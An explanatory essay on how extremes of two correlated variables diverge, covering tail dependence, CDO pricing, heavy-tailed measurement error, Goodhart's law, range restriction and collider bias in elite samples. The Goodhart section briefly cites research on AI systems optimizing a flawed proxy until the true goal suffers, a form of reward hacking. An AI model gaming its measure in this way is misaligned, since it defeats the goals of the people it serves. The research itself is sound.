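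Heavy tails in each variable are not enough to make the extremes coincide. An experiment in *Some Remarks on T-copulas* (2010) shows this with variables that have 3 degrees of freedom, and therefore very heavy tails, built from normal pairs correlated at 0.9. When both variables shared one random scale factor, the correlation among cases far out in the tail stayed high, at about 0.8. When each variable had its own independent factor, the tail correlation was low and even became slightly negative. Each variable had the same heavy tail in both versions. (A tail correlation is a different quantity from λ, and restricting the range changes it, but the contrast between the two versions comes from the shared factor.)

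Tail dependence doesn't require the individual variables to have heavy tails either. Replacing each value in a set of Student t pairs with the normal value at the same rank makes each variable exactly normal but leaves λ at 0.25. Heavy tails can affect selection in another way when one measure is a sum that includes the other, as the next section explains.

An event that affects both variables can make their extremes coincide, as a shared scale can. In *Multivariate extreme value theory*, Naveau and Segers (2024) write the standard model of coinciding extremes by setting each variable, on a suitable scale, equal to a common shock E plus its own term, which is zero or negative. The largest value in the group always equals E, and the others fall below it by amounts that do not depend on the size of E. A bigger shock therefore raises them all. Naveau and Segers contrast this with heavy rain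 from convective storms, which covers such a small area that two distant places seldom have it at the same time. The model therefore does not suit such rain at distant places.

### Credit pricing before 2008

The most famous dispute about λ is in finance. Before 2008, banks sold collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds and divide the losses into slices. The junior slices absorb the first losses, so the senior slices lose money only if a large share of the pool defaults. The value of the senior slices therefore depends heavily on joint extremes. Around 2000, the quantitative analyst David Li proposed using a copula to link borrowers' default times, and the Gaussian version became the market standard.

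In *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) cited Li's work and wrote that the right dependence structure for pricing such credit products was still debated.

A simplified model of a loan pool shows how much the choice of copula can matter. Each borrower has a hidden score and defaults if it falls below a threshold. A Gaussian or Student t copula links the scores, and every pair has the same correlation parameter ρ. The pool is very large, and its senior slice loses money only if more than 30 per cent of the loans default.

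| Copula | Chance that a given loan defaults | ρ | Chance that the senior slice loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.2 | 0.43% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5% | 0.2 | 2.7% |
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.2 | 3.5% |

Replacing the Gaussian copula with the Student t raises the risk to the senior slice from about one in 230 to one in 37, even though ρ and the risk of each individual loan stay the same. This is what critics mean when they say that the Gaussian copula understated the danger of many defaults at once. The best-known version of this criticism is Felix Salmon's 2009 Wired article, which called Li's formula the one that killed Wall Street.

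The last two rows of the table weaken the charge against the Gaussian copula. They keep that copula and change only an input, yet the risk rises about as much as it does when the copula is changed, or more. After 2006, house prices fell across the whole United States, and this shared shock raised both the default rate and the tendency of loans to default together. A bank that had estimated these inputs from years of rising prices would have badly underestimated the risk of its senior slices with either copula. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed the people who built and used these models and found that many of them knew the Gaussian copula's weaknesses. Banks kept using it partly because it gave traders a common way to communicate prices.

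The losses on senior slices are therefore not enough to show that the copula was at fault. Given the same inputs, the Gaussian copula did make those slices look safer than a copula with a positive λ would have. But optimistic inputs could produce an error just as large, and the two errors compounded each other.

### Why data rarely settle whether λ is zero

Choosing a better copula would require evidence about λ, but there is little because λ describes a limit that no sample reaches. In a sample of 5,000 cases, only five are in the top 0.1 per cent on X. At ρ = 0.5, on average 0.27 of those five would also be in the top 0.1 per cent on Y for normal data, and 1.3 for the Student t. Getting more cases requires a lower threshold, where the normal distribution also has many joint high scores.

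Frahm and colleagues tested six methods of estimating λ on 1,000 simulated samples from a distribution with ρ = 0.5 and a true λ of zero. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the average estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. The method with the highest average did not improve with more data, giving about 0.36 at 250, 1,000 and 5,000 cases. At the largest size, its estimates had an SD of only 0.01, so its usual error bars would have been narrow even though the estimate was 34 SDs from the true value.

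In another test, Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, for which λ is zero, and 2,000 from a Gumbel copula with a λ of about 0.64. The scatterplots looked much the same, and one standard estimator gave nearly the same value for both at every threshold. Tail dependence can also be missed when it exists. When they converted heavy-tailed data with strong tail dependence to percentiles using fitted normal curves instead of the actual ranks, the dependence almost disappeared from the plot.

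Some alternatives to the Gaussian copula are even harder to distinguish from it. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* uses simulated Student copulas with 3 to 50 degrees of freedom to find out when a test can detect the difference. With 20 degrees of freedom and ρ = 0.5, λ is only about 0.015, so distinguishing it from zero would take a very large sample.

Frahm and colleagues advise testing for tail dependence before estimating it, and comparing several methods on the same data. λ can also miss dependence altogether, because it is based only on equally rare values of both variables. In *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) argue that the standard measures can understate tail dependence for this reason. They prove that this does not happen with the Gaussian copula, for which the standard measures are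 already at their maximum.

Draisma and colleagues developed a method that estimates η from the data, so the analyst does not have to decide about λ in advance. It counts joint extremes at a moderate threshold, where there are enough of them, and uses η to project the count to more extreme thresholds. In normal data with ρ = 0.5, about 0.13 per cent of cases are in the top 1 per cent on both variables. An analyst who assumed a positive λ would divide this by 10 to estimate the share in the top 0.1 per cent on both, and get 0.013 per cent. With η = 0.75, the divisor is 10^(4/3), or about 22, and the estimate is 0.006 per cent. The true figure is 0.0054 per cent, so assuming that extremes persist would overstate the risk by a factor of more than two. Critics of the Gaussian copula say it makes the opposite error and understates risk. Draisma and colleagues applied their method to water levels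 and waves at a point on the Dutch coast, where a joint extreme can threaten the sea defences.

### More than two variables

With three or more variables, checking every pair for tail dependence is not enough. Das and Fasen-Hartmann distinguish pairwise asymptotic independence, in which λ is zero for every pair, from a stricter condition they call mutual asymptotic independence. Under the stricter condition, if an observation is extreme on any set of the variables, the chance that it is equally extreme on one more approaches zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises.

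A normal distribution always meets the pairwise condition, provided that no variable is an exact combination of the others, but it can fail the mutual one. In an example from Das and Fasen-Hartmann, the first two variables have correlation ρ, and each has correlation √2ρ with the third. Take ρ = 0.6, which makes the other correlations about 0.85. If the first two variables are both t SDs above average, the expected value of the third is

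2√2ρt/(1 + ρ) = 1.06t.

The expected value of the third variable is therefore already above t, so no luck is needed to reach it. Few cases are extreme on the first two variables, but as t grows, nearly all of those cases are extreme on the third as well. When ρ = 1/(2√2 − 1), or about 0.55, the expected value of the third variable is exactly t. When ρ is lower, the expected value falls below t by an amount that grows with t, as it does with two variables.

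Das and Fasen-Hartmann also proved that for any k ≥ 2, some normal distribution with more than k variables meets the condition for every set of k variables but fails it for some set of k + 1. Naveau and Segers note that the extremes of several variables have no equivalent of the correlation matrix, the table of pairwise correlations that completely describes how normal variables depend on one another. A bank that tests its investments two at a time can therefore find λ = 0 for every pair and still misjudge how likely a third is to fail once two have failed.

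## How tail shape decides what an extreme score means

A larger group gives a better leader only as long as the average Y keeps rising with X. When X is a noisy reading of the thing wanted, the shape of the tails decides whether that continues at the extremes. As with the trial in the first section, write the score as

S = V + E,

where V is the true value and E is an error independent of V. A very high S needs a high V, a high E or some of each, and the likely mix depends on which of the two produces extreme values more readily.

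### One enormous part or several moderate ones

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines polling 50 students in a lecture. If their total height is unusually large, many of them are probably rather tall, a pattern Wierman calls a conspiracy. If they have 1,025,000 Instagram followers in total, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million, a pattern Wierman calls a catastrophe. The textbook reviewed in MAA's *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* calls the catastrophe pattern the principle of a single big jump.

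Suppose the chance that a quantity exceeds x is about e^(−x^c), so that a smaller c means a heavier tail. Two independent quantities of this kind can reach a total of 10 as 5 + 5 or as 10 + 0. The even split has a probability of roughly e^(−2 × 5^c) and the lopsided one roughly e^(−10^c), so the even split is more likely when c is above 1 and the lopsided one is more likely when c is below 1.

At c = 2, which is close to a bell curve, the exponent is −50 for the even split and −100 for the lopsided one, so the even split is far more likely. At c = 1/2, which gives a heavy tail, the exponents are −4.5 and −3.2, so the lopsided split is more likely. At c = 1, the exponential distribution, both exponents are −10, and every way of dividing the total is about equally likely.

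If V and E have light tails, a very high score usually means that both are fairly high, whereas if they have heavy tails, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of the score.

### Three errors with the same typical size

Let V be standard normal, with density φ, and let the error have density g. The density of the scores, f(s), is the integral of φ(v)g(s − v) over all v, and the expected value at a given score is

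E[V | S = s] = ∫ v φ(v) g(s − v) dv / f(s).

For a bell curve, φ′(v) = −vφ(v). Integrating by parts therefore turns the top of the fraction into −f′(s), which gives

E[V | S = s] = −f′(s)/f(s).

The expected value equals the proportional rate at which scores become rarer around s. Everything now depends on how fast the scores thin out.

If the error is normal with an SD of σ, the scores are normal with variance 1 + σ², and the formula gives an expected V of s/(1 + σ²). Expected V therefore rises in proportion to the score, without limit. At σ = 1, it is half the score, as in the trial example.

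A Laplace error has two exponential tails set back to back, with density proportional to e^(−|e|/b). For any v below s, the weight on that value is φ(v)e^(−(s − v)/b), which is proportional to

e^(−v²/2 + v/b).

This is a bell curve centred on 1/b, and it depends on s only because the expression changes at v = s. As s grows, that point soon lies too far out to matter. Expected V therefore levels off at 1/b, and any further increase in the score is evidence only of a larger error.

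A Cauchy error has density proportional to 1/(γ² + e²), where γ sets its scale. For large s, the density of scores f(s) falls roughly as 1/s², so −f′(s)/f(s) is about 2/s, which approaches zero as s grows. An error of 100 is only about 6 per cent less likely than an error of 97. A score of 100 is therefore almost as likely with a V of 0 as with a V of 3, and is almost no evidence for one value over the other.

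The table gives expected V for a normal error with σ = 1, a Laplace error with b = 1 and a Cauchy error with γ = 0.7. In each case half of all errors are smaller than about 0.7 in size.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

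The three columns are nearly the same at a score of 1, so it would be hard to tell from ordinary cases which kind of error is present. With the Cauchy error, expected V peaks at 0.92 when the score is about 2.4, then falls so far that a score of 10 is weaker evidence of quality than a score of 1.

These differences also affect the top scorer in a group. Among 1,000 cases, the top scorer's expected V is about 2.3 with normal error, 1.0 with Laplace error and 0.01 with Cauchy error. Among a million cases, it rises to about 3.4 with normal error but stays at about 1.0 with Laplace error. With Cauchy error, picking the top scorer is about as good as picking a case at random.

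The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice because its variance is infinite, which leaves the correlation between S and V undefined. But expected V also returns to the average under heavy-tailed errors with finite variance. If the error's density falls like 1/s^k for any k, expected V eventually falls like k/s. A Student t error with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to an SD of 1, gives S and V a correlation of 0.71, the same as the normal error does, yet expected V still returns to zero at very high scores. A selector therefore cannot tell from the correlation whether a higher score means a higher expected V.

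### Where a heavy-tailed error can come from

Errors pooled across measurements can have a heavy tail even if each measurement's error is normally distributed. In *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, Neyman imagines a reader of 2,000 trials who does not know how noisy each one was. Suppose half have an error SD of 1 and half an SD of 3. The higher a score, the more likely it came from a noisier trial, in which case the reader should divide it by ten rather than two. Expected quality climbs to about 0.64 at a score of 2.5 and drops to about 0.52 at 4.5. It then rises again, because the trial is almost certainly one of the noisier half and no trial is noisier than that.

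Neyman then removes the ceiling and lets the SD follow a log-normal distribution, so that most trials have an SD between 1 and 3 but a few have a much larger one. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, when the score is about 2.8, and falls at higher scores. No result could persuade this reader that a treatment is in the top quarter. Uncertainty about the SD seems a more realistic problem than a Cauchy error, since few people who rely on a published number know how much error it contains.

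Statisticians have long considered the same behaviour desirable. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) connects it to Bayesian work on rejecting outliers, which Anthony O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi reviewed in 2012. In that work, an observation that conflicts too sharply with everything else does not affect the estimate. Broadly, this happens when the noise has a fatter tail than the signal.

### When the true value has the heavier tail

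If the two distributions are swapped, so that V is Cauchy with a scale of 1 and the error is normal with an SD of 1, the formula above now gives the expected error, which is about 2/s. A score of 100 then implies a true value of about 99.98.

The leaders coincide as well. In a group of 1,000, the highest V is typically around 460 and the next highest around 190, and errors of one or two units seldom close such a gap. The same case leads on both measures more than 99 times in 100. Larger groups make this more likely, whereas with two normal variables they make it less likely. Here the tails do not come apart, much as a mistake of a few thousand dollars in valuing fortunes would not change who is the richest person in the world. (In the terms of the previous section, λ = 1.)

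Only data can show which of the two situations a selector faces, and medical trials may be closer to this one than Neyman's example suggests. A reader's comment under *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?* describes an analysis of more than 20,000 effects from Cochrane, a database of medical reviews. Measured in units of their own standard error, the effects fitted a Cauchy distribution very well. On that basis, a selector should discount small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all.

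If V and E have equally heavy tails, an extreme score S comes almost entirely from one of them, and either is equally likely to be the source. V is therefore probably either close to S or quite ordinary, so the average V at that score is a poor summary.

### The general conditions

These cases bear on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Thomas and Kwa ask when selecting for very high S fails to improve V at all. They assume V and E are independent, keep only cases with S ≥ t, and let t grow.

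Their negative result is that E[V | S ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average for everyone, under the following conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as one error does, as the single-big-jump principle implies.
- V's tail is lighter than E's by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(E > t) tends to zero.

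The linear factor in the last condition accounts for the few cases that score above t because V is itself above t. They make up a share of about P(V > t)/P(E > t) of all cases above t, and each has a V of more than t, so they contribute on the order of t × P(V > t)/P(E > t) to the average V. If V's tail falls like t^(−2.5) and E's like t^(−2), their share shrinks towards zero while their contribution grows like √t. The average V of the top scorers then rises without limit, even though nearly all of them have an ordinary V.

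The positive result requires an error whose tail is lighter than any exponential, meaning that P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) tends to zero. Normal and bounded errors meet this condition. E[V | S ≥ t] then grows without limit for any V that has a finite mean and no upper bound. A Laplace error is light-tailed in the usual sense, but neither theorem covers it. Its ratio converges to e^(−1/b), and expected V converges to a level above the average instead of growing without limit.

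"Catastrophic" here means only that selection does no better than chance. It can't do worse when the error is independent of V, because for any fixed error e, a case passes the threshold if V ≥ t − e, and requiring V to be above some level can't lower its average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the contrast between light and heavy tails to AI models trained under a limit on KL divergence, which a later section discusses.

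El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, judge the score differently, by its correlation with V among the top scorers. For normal V and E, this correlation falls very slowly to zero as the cutoff for top scorers rises. They also study a V spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error averaging 0.1, expected V levels off at 0.90, and the correlation among the top scorers is exactly zero.

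If the error follows a power law instead, expected V first rises and then sinks back to 0.5, and the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative. This happens because a power-law error tends to overshoot in proportion to the gap between V and the threshold. For example, if the error's density falls like 1/x^3.5 and the threshold is 4, a case with V = 1 needs an error of at least 3, and the cases that pass score 6.0 on average. A case with V = 0 needs an error of at least 4, and those that pass average 6.7, so the passing cases with lower V have higher scores on average.

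When V and E both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1 if V has the sufficiently heavier tail, and turns negative if the error does. (They state the negative result for any error with the heavier tail, but their formula gives a positive correlation when the two exponents differ by less than one. That matches the jackpots described above.)

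They also warn that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At ρ = 0.9 that would mean keeping the top 48 per cent, and at ρ = 0.99 the top 14 per cent. As a general rule this is far too strict, because it comes from the case of a bounded V with a power-law error. With a normal error, expected V keeps rising however selective one is. In one of their examples, where both V and E follow power laws, the formula gives a limit of one in 256, but the harm appears only at about one in four million.

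### When the error depends on the value

Except where noted, these results assume that V and E are independent, which is their weakest point. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that people worry about Goodhart's law because a measure behaves differently in different circumstances. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of inanimate copies of them. That kind of error is unlike random noise added in the same way to every case. Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in practice. For instance, more ambitious plans probably vary more in their true value and are also harder to judge.

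Even a harmless-looking dependence between the error and V can change the result. If V is standard normal and every case has a normal error with an SD of 2, expected V at a score of s is s/5, which grows without limit as s rises. If cases more than 1 SD from the average in V have no error and the rest keep theirs, the measure is more accurate, but the limit of expected V as s rises is at most 1. The exceptional cases no longer have errors that could raise their scores, so the highest scores go to ordinary cases with enormous errors.

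Selection can also lower V. An exercise in the same post is to find an example in which the error averages zero at every value of V, yet selection drives V towards minus infinity. One solution gives V the density ½e^(−|v|). The error is zero when V is positive. When V is negative, a coin toss makes the error either +(V² − V) or −(V² − V), and the positive error gives a score of V². A score of 25 or more requires either a V of at least 25 or a V of −5 or below with a positive error. The second is about 240 million times as likely, and the average V among those scoring 25 or more is −6.

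In that example the errors grow as V gets worse, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the same disaster is possible when the error has the same variance at every V, provided that its tail is heavier where V is lower. They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, with a measure that underestimates how far past content shifts the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They do not present this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest measured score can give a result far below the best, even when the correlation is 0.8.

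Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, aim to drop the assumption of independence. They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Expected V above the threshold | Correlation of S and V above the threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to V's maximum | Stays positive | Power-law V, normal error |
| Benign | Rises to V's maximum | Falls to zero | Normal V, normal error |
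| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition | Normal V, Laplace or Cauchy error |
| Strong | Falls to V's minimum | Not part of the definition | The coin-toss case |

The meaning of "strong" has changed since the 2024 paper, where it meant a negative correlation among the top scorers. An evenly spread V with a power-law error was strong in that sense but is weak under the new definition, because expected V returns to the average, not the minimum. The strong outcome, as now defined, cannot happen when errors are independent.

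Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two kinds of dependence. In one, V and E are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. Expected V above a high threshold t is then about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × t,

so the outcome is benign whatever the covariance. This is reassuring but adds little. If V and E are jointly normal then so are V and S, and the ordinary regression formula for a bivariate normal distribution already gives the answer.

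In the other, V is exponential with a mean of 1, and a low V makes a large error more likely. Given V, the chance that the error exceeds x is e^(−V(u − 1)), where u = (x/η)^(b − 1), η is the smallest possible error and b now sets the weight of the tail. Averaged over V, this chance is 1/u, a power law in x. Among cases with errors above x, V is exponential with a mean of 1/u. As x rises, expected V falls towards zero, its minimum, so the outcome is strong.

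Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that a lighter-tailed error makes V fall faster in this example. This is true at a fixed score, but a lighter tail also means fewer cases reach that score. When a fixed fraction of cases is selected, the tail makes almost no difference, because the fraction and the expected V are both about 1/u. For example, selecting the top 1 per cent gives an expected V of about 0.01 whatever the tail.

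The 2025 paper answers the objection only partly. It confirms that the kind of dependence can matter as much as the tails, but its evidence is one family where the answer was already available and one example built so that the worst cases have the largest errors. It does not establish what happens when V is heavy-tailed and depends on the error, or give a general test for which kinds of dependence do harm.

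These theorems prove that strong Goodhart cases exist, but not that they are common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) nonetheless cites both papers in arguing that a strong Goodhart regime is plausibly the default for AI systems under heavy optimization. For selection to drive V down, the largest errors have to occur in cases that are bad rather than merely ordinary. Whether they do depends on how the measure goes wrong in the particular setting, which can't be inferred from the correlation or the shape of the error's tail.

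## Why correlations shrink or reverse inside elite groups

Researchers who want to know what makes people exceptional often study people who already are, such as professional athletes or doctoral students. Within such a group, a trait that matters a great deal in the whole population can seem to make no difference, or even to do harm. Selection alone can produce both results. If everyone in a group has nearly the same height, height cannot explain much of the difference in their skill. And if either of two strengths is enough to get into the group, many members will have one and lack the other.

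### Less variation, less correlation

Take the equation Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z again, and keep only the cases within some range of X. The SD of X falls from 1 to a smaller number, u. Selecting on X reveals nothing about Z, so Z keeps its SD of 1. Within the slice, the variance of Y is therefore ρ²u² + 1 − ρ², and the covariance of X and Y is ρu². Dividing the covariance by the two SDs gives the new correlation:

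ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

Statisticians call this change range restriction. The table applies the formula to a bivariate normal distribution with ρ = 0.5.

| Slice of X | SD of X in the slice (u) | Correlation in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Top one in a million | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Middle tenth | 0.07 | 0.04 |

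The correlation falls towards the top, but it is lowest in the middle tenth. People cluster near the average, so the middle tenth spans only a quarter of an SD, whereas the top hundredth starts at 2.3 SDs and has no upper limit. In the formula, the correlation within a group depends on the spread of X, not on how extreme the cases are. In every row, one more SD of X still adds half an SD to the expected Y, so a lower correlation doesn't mean that X has stopped mattering.

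That last point depends on how researchers choose the sample. Studies of experts usually select on Y, the skill itself. The correlation then shrinks by the same formula, with u now the SD of Y, but the slope shrinks too. Among the top 1% on Y, one more SD of X goes with only 0.06 SD more Y, because people with a low X get into the group only if their other advantages were unusually large. Treating that slope as the benefit of extra X would understate the benefit eightfold.

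A weak correlation is also hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, a study needs about 29 people if the correlation is 0.5 and about 250 if it is 0.18. Small studies of elite groups will therefore often find "no significant relationship" with a trait that matters a lot.

A researcher who knows u can run the formula backwards. If r is the correlation in the slice, then

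ρ = r / √(u² + r²(1 − u²)).

Correcting for range restriction magnifies sampling error. With 100 people from the top 1%, r has a standard error of about 0.1, so when the observed r is 0.18, the true value in that group could easily be 0.08 or 0.28. Those values correct to a ρ of 0.25 and 0.68. The correction also assumes that the same straight line holds over the whole range, which is often what is in dispute.

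### What studies of experts leave out

Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, argue that researchers have often mistaken this shrinkage for evidence that a trait stops mattering among experts. They are most concerned with samples that lack either the best performers or the people who score highest on the trait, or both. The 90 players in one chess study they discuss had Elo ratings (points based on results against other players) from 1,311 to 2,387, while the world's top ten averaged 2,789 in 2019. A test that is too easy can cause the same problem. More than 2,000 pupils in the American high school class of 2018 had perfect SAT scores, so their scores could not show differences in ability among them.

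Missing even a few people at the very top of an elite group lowers the correlation substantially. At ρ = 0.5, the correlation within the top 1% on X is 0.18. If the sample misses the top tenth of that group, the correlation drops to 0.11.

To show that differences among experts can still matter, Kell and Wai compared people at two levels of success. About 43 per cent of American billionaires had attended a university whose average test scores were at roughly the level of the top 1 per cent of the population, compared with 34 per cent of people worth at least $30 million. The figures were 41 per cent for senators and 21 per cent for members of the House of Representatives. The direction fits their argument, but a place at an elite university is a poor stand-in for ability. It also brings useful connections and is easier to get with family money, and both of these help people to become senators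 or billionaires. (Their other example follows people who scored in the top 1 per cent as children, whose careers a later section covers.)

Range restriction can distort estimates of how people improve, as well as correlations. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared two chess databases of about 120,000 players each. The international federation, FIDE, at first listed only players of master strength and later added weaker ones. The German federation lists all its members, including novices. In the FIDE data, the typical player appears at about age 10 with a rating of 1,900 and then improves slowly. In the German data, players start much lower and improve quickly. A researcher with only the FIDE data would miss most of the learning, as well as everyone who gave up before becoming good.

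Kell and Wai also mention that the correlation between height and performance among professional basketball players is trivial and sometimes negative. Range restriction can explain a trivial correlation but not a negative one, because the formula above always gives a result with the same sign as ρ.

### Two ways onto the team

In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey recalls that the shorter players on his college volleyball team consistently jumped higher than the taller ones. Short legs have no mechanical advantage in jumping, though he wondered whether they did, and a 2003 study found no significant relationship between height and jumping ability. Height and jumping ability both help a volleyball player, so short players made the team only if they could jump high.

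This is collider bias, also known as Berkson's paradox. A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence, such as a place on the team. Studying only people with a particular value of the collider creates an association between the two influences or changes an existing one.

The size of the effect is easy to work out when people qualify on a simple total. Suppose a college admits applicants on A + B, where A and B are two traits on bell curves, each with an SD of 1, and r is their correlation. The total, A + B, has a variance of 2(1 + r). The difference, A − B, has a variance of 2(1 − r) and is independent of the total. Admission multiplies the variance of the total by some factor u² and leaves the difference alone. Among the students admitted, the correlation of A and B is therefore

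((1 + r)u² − (1 − r)) / ((1 + r)u² + (1 − r)).

At r = 0.5, the correlation among those admitted is +0.04 if the college takes the top half, −0.33 if it takes the top tenth and −0.55 if it takes the top hundredth. It turns negative once the college admits fewer than about 44 per cent. Applicants' totals vary more than the differences between their two scores, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the other. Selection leaves a group whose totals are nearly alike, so its members differ mainly in how their totals divide between the two scores.

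Downey found the same reversal in the SAT scores of about 1,400 young Americans. Their mathematics and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.73 overall. The correlation was −0.33 among those with a combined score of at least 1320, a plausible cutoff for an elite university, and −0.84 among those between 1200 and 1300, who might attend a slightly less selective one. When everyone's total is almost the same, people who score higher on one part must score lower on the other.

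The reversal at the elite university is stronger than bell curves would produce. With the same starting correlation and the same share admitted, the formula gives a correlation very close to zero. The difference probably comes from the test's ceiling of 800 on each part, which squeezes the highest totals together.

Berkson's paradox is named after Joseph Berkson, who warned in 1946 against drawing conclusions from hospital patients. At the time, some doctors were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes because they thought the two conditions went together. In Downey's simplified version of Berkson's example, 3 per cent of people have gall bladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes, and either condition makes a person more likely to be in hospital. Among the hospital patients, 5.7 per cent of those with diabetes have gall bladder disease, compared with 13.4 per cent of those without.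 The rate is higher among patients without diabetes because they must be in hospital for some other reason, and gall bladder disease is one of the possible reasons.

### Do GRE scores predict who finishes a PhD?

A dispute over the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a set of tests that many American universities have used to choose doctoral students, involves both range restriction and collider bias. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, analysed the records of 3,962 students who began physics PhDs at 24 American programmes between 2000 and 2010. They estimated how a student's chance of finishing depended on undergraduate grades and three GRE scores: quantitative, verbal and physics. They held constant gender, race, citizenship and the programme's rank (in three tiers).

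Undergraduate grades predicted completion in every analysis. Scores on the verbal and physics tests never predicted it significantly. Scores on the quantitative test did for all students and for all Americans, but not for American men or women separately. Miller and colleagues concluded that the tests predict completion less well than admissions committees assume. They added that minimum scores, which about a quarter of programmes publish, disproportionately exclude women and several ethnic minorities.

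In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019), the physicist Michael Weissman attacked the original paper's statistics. He complained, among other things, that it blurs the difference between failing to find an effect and finding that there is none. The estimates support this complaint. American students at the 90th percentile on the physics test were about 7 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to about twice that estimate. The quantitative test's estimated effect was at least as large for men and women separately as for the two together, so it lost statistical significance in the separate groups because the samples were smaller.

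Weissman's more serious objection is that comparing students within a tier hides some of the test's predictive value. Highly ranked programmes choose students partly for their GRE scores and partly for strengths that the model leaves out, such as research experience. A student with a low score in a top programme probably had one of those strengths, which may also help the student to finish. In Weissman's illustration, two strengths are unrelated among applicants, and a programme admits the half with the highest combined score. Among the students admitted, the correlation between the two strengths is −0.47, which matches the formula above.

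Suppose that completion depends equally on GRE scores and on other strengths, that the two are unrelated among applicants, and that their sum alone determines which of three equal-sized tiers a student enters. In a simple linear model, comparing students within tiers would then make the effect of the GRE look about a third of its true size. Real admissions don't sort students nearly this neatly, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

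Leaving the tiers out, though, could overstate the GRE's effect. Students in highly ranked programmes had about twice the odds of finishing, and Miller and colleagues said they could not tell whether those programmes chose stronger students or supported them better. If support is the reason, an analysis without tiers would attribute some of the effect of that support to the GRE.

Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria”*, defended the original analyses. When they dropped the tiers and allowed for differences between individual programmes instead, they got much the same result for the physics test. But this does not remove the collider, because students within one programme have also passed through the same admissions process. A low scorer there is still likely to have had other strengths.

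They also said that range restriction was not a problem for the physics and verbal tests and only a minor one for the quantitative test. The original paper had pointed out that its students covered the full range of scores. But a full range across 24 programmes doesn't imply a full range within a tier, and a sample can contain a few very low scores and still have a small SD.

A highly selective sample can be misleading. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* discusses data from four leading state universities, where men who left their science PhDs had higher average GRE scores (742) than men who completed them (723). Almost nobody at those universities had a low score, so the data could not show how low scorers would have done. The physics dispute has the same problem, because an admissions committee has to choose among all applicants, and records of admitted students do not show how the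 rejected ones would have done.

### Young stars and adult champions

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) combined 19 datasets on 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. It reported that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are mostly different people. It also reported that the very best adults had performed worse when young than adults just below them, and had spent less time practising their main discipline and more time on others.

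According to Güllich and colleagues, youth and adult elites are "nearly 90%" different people in sport, in chess and among top students. In sport, 82 per cent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did not do so as seniors, and 72 per cent of senior internationals had not been junior internationals. To combine two such figures, they divide the number of people in both groups by the number in either. If a is the share of young stars who become adult stars, and b is the share of adult stars who were young stars, the overlap is

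1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1).

If 18 of 100 junior internationals go on to compete as seniors, and those 18 make up 28 per cent of the senior internationals, there are about 64 seniors. The two groups then contain 146 different people, of whom 18, or about 12 per cent, competed at both levels. That is close to the 13 per cent that Güllich and colleagues report.

This measure makes the groups look more separate than many readers would expect, especially when they differ in size. If everyone in the top 1 per cent on one measure were also in the top 5 per cent on the other, the overlap would be 1 out of 5, and the groups would count as 80 per cent different. If the two measures were unrelated, the figure would be 99 per cent. Güllich and colleagues report 99 per cent for children in the top 1 per cent of cognitive ability and adults in the top 5 per cent of earners. On a scale that runs only from 80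 to 99, this figure is a poor measure of the strength of the relationship, since it would still be 98 per cent if the high-ability children were twice as likely as average to become top earners.

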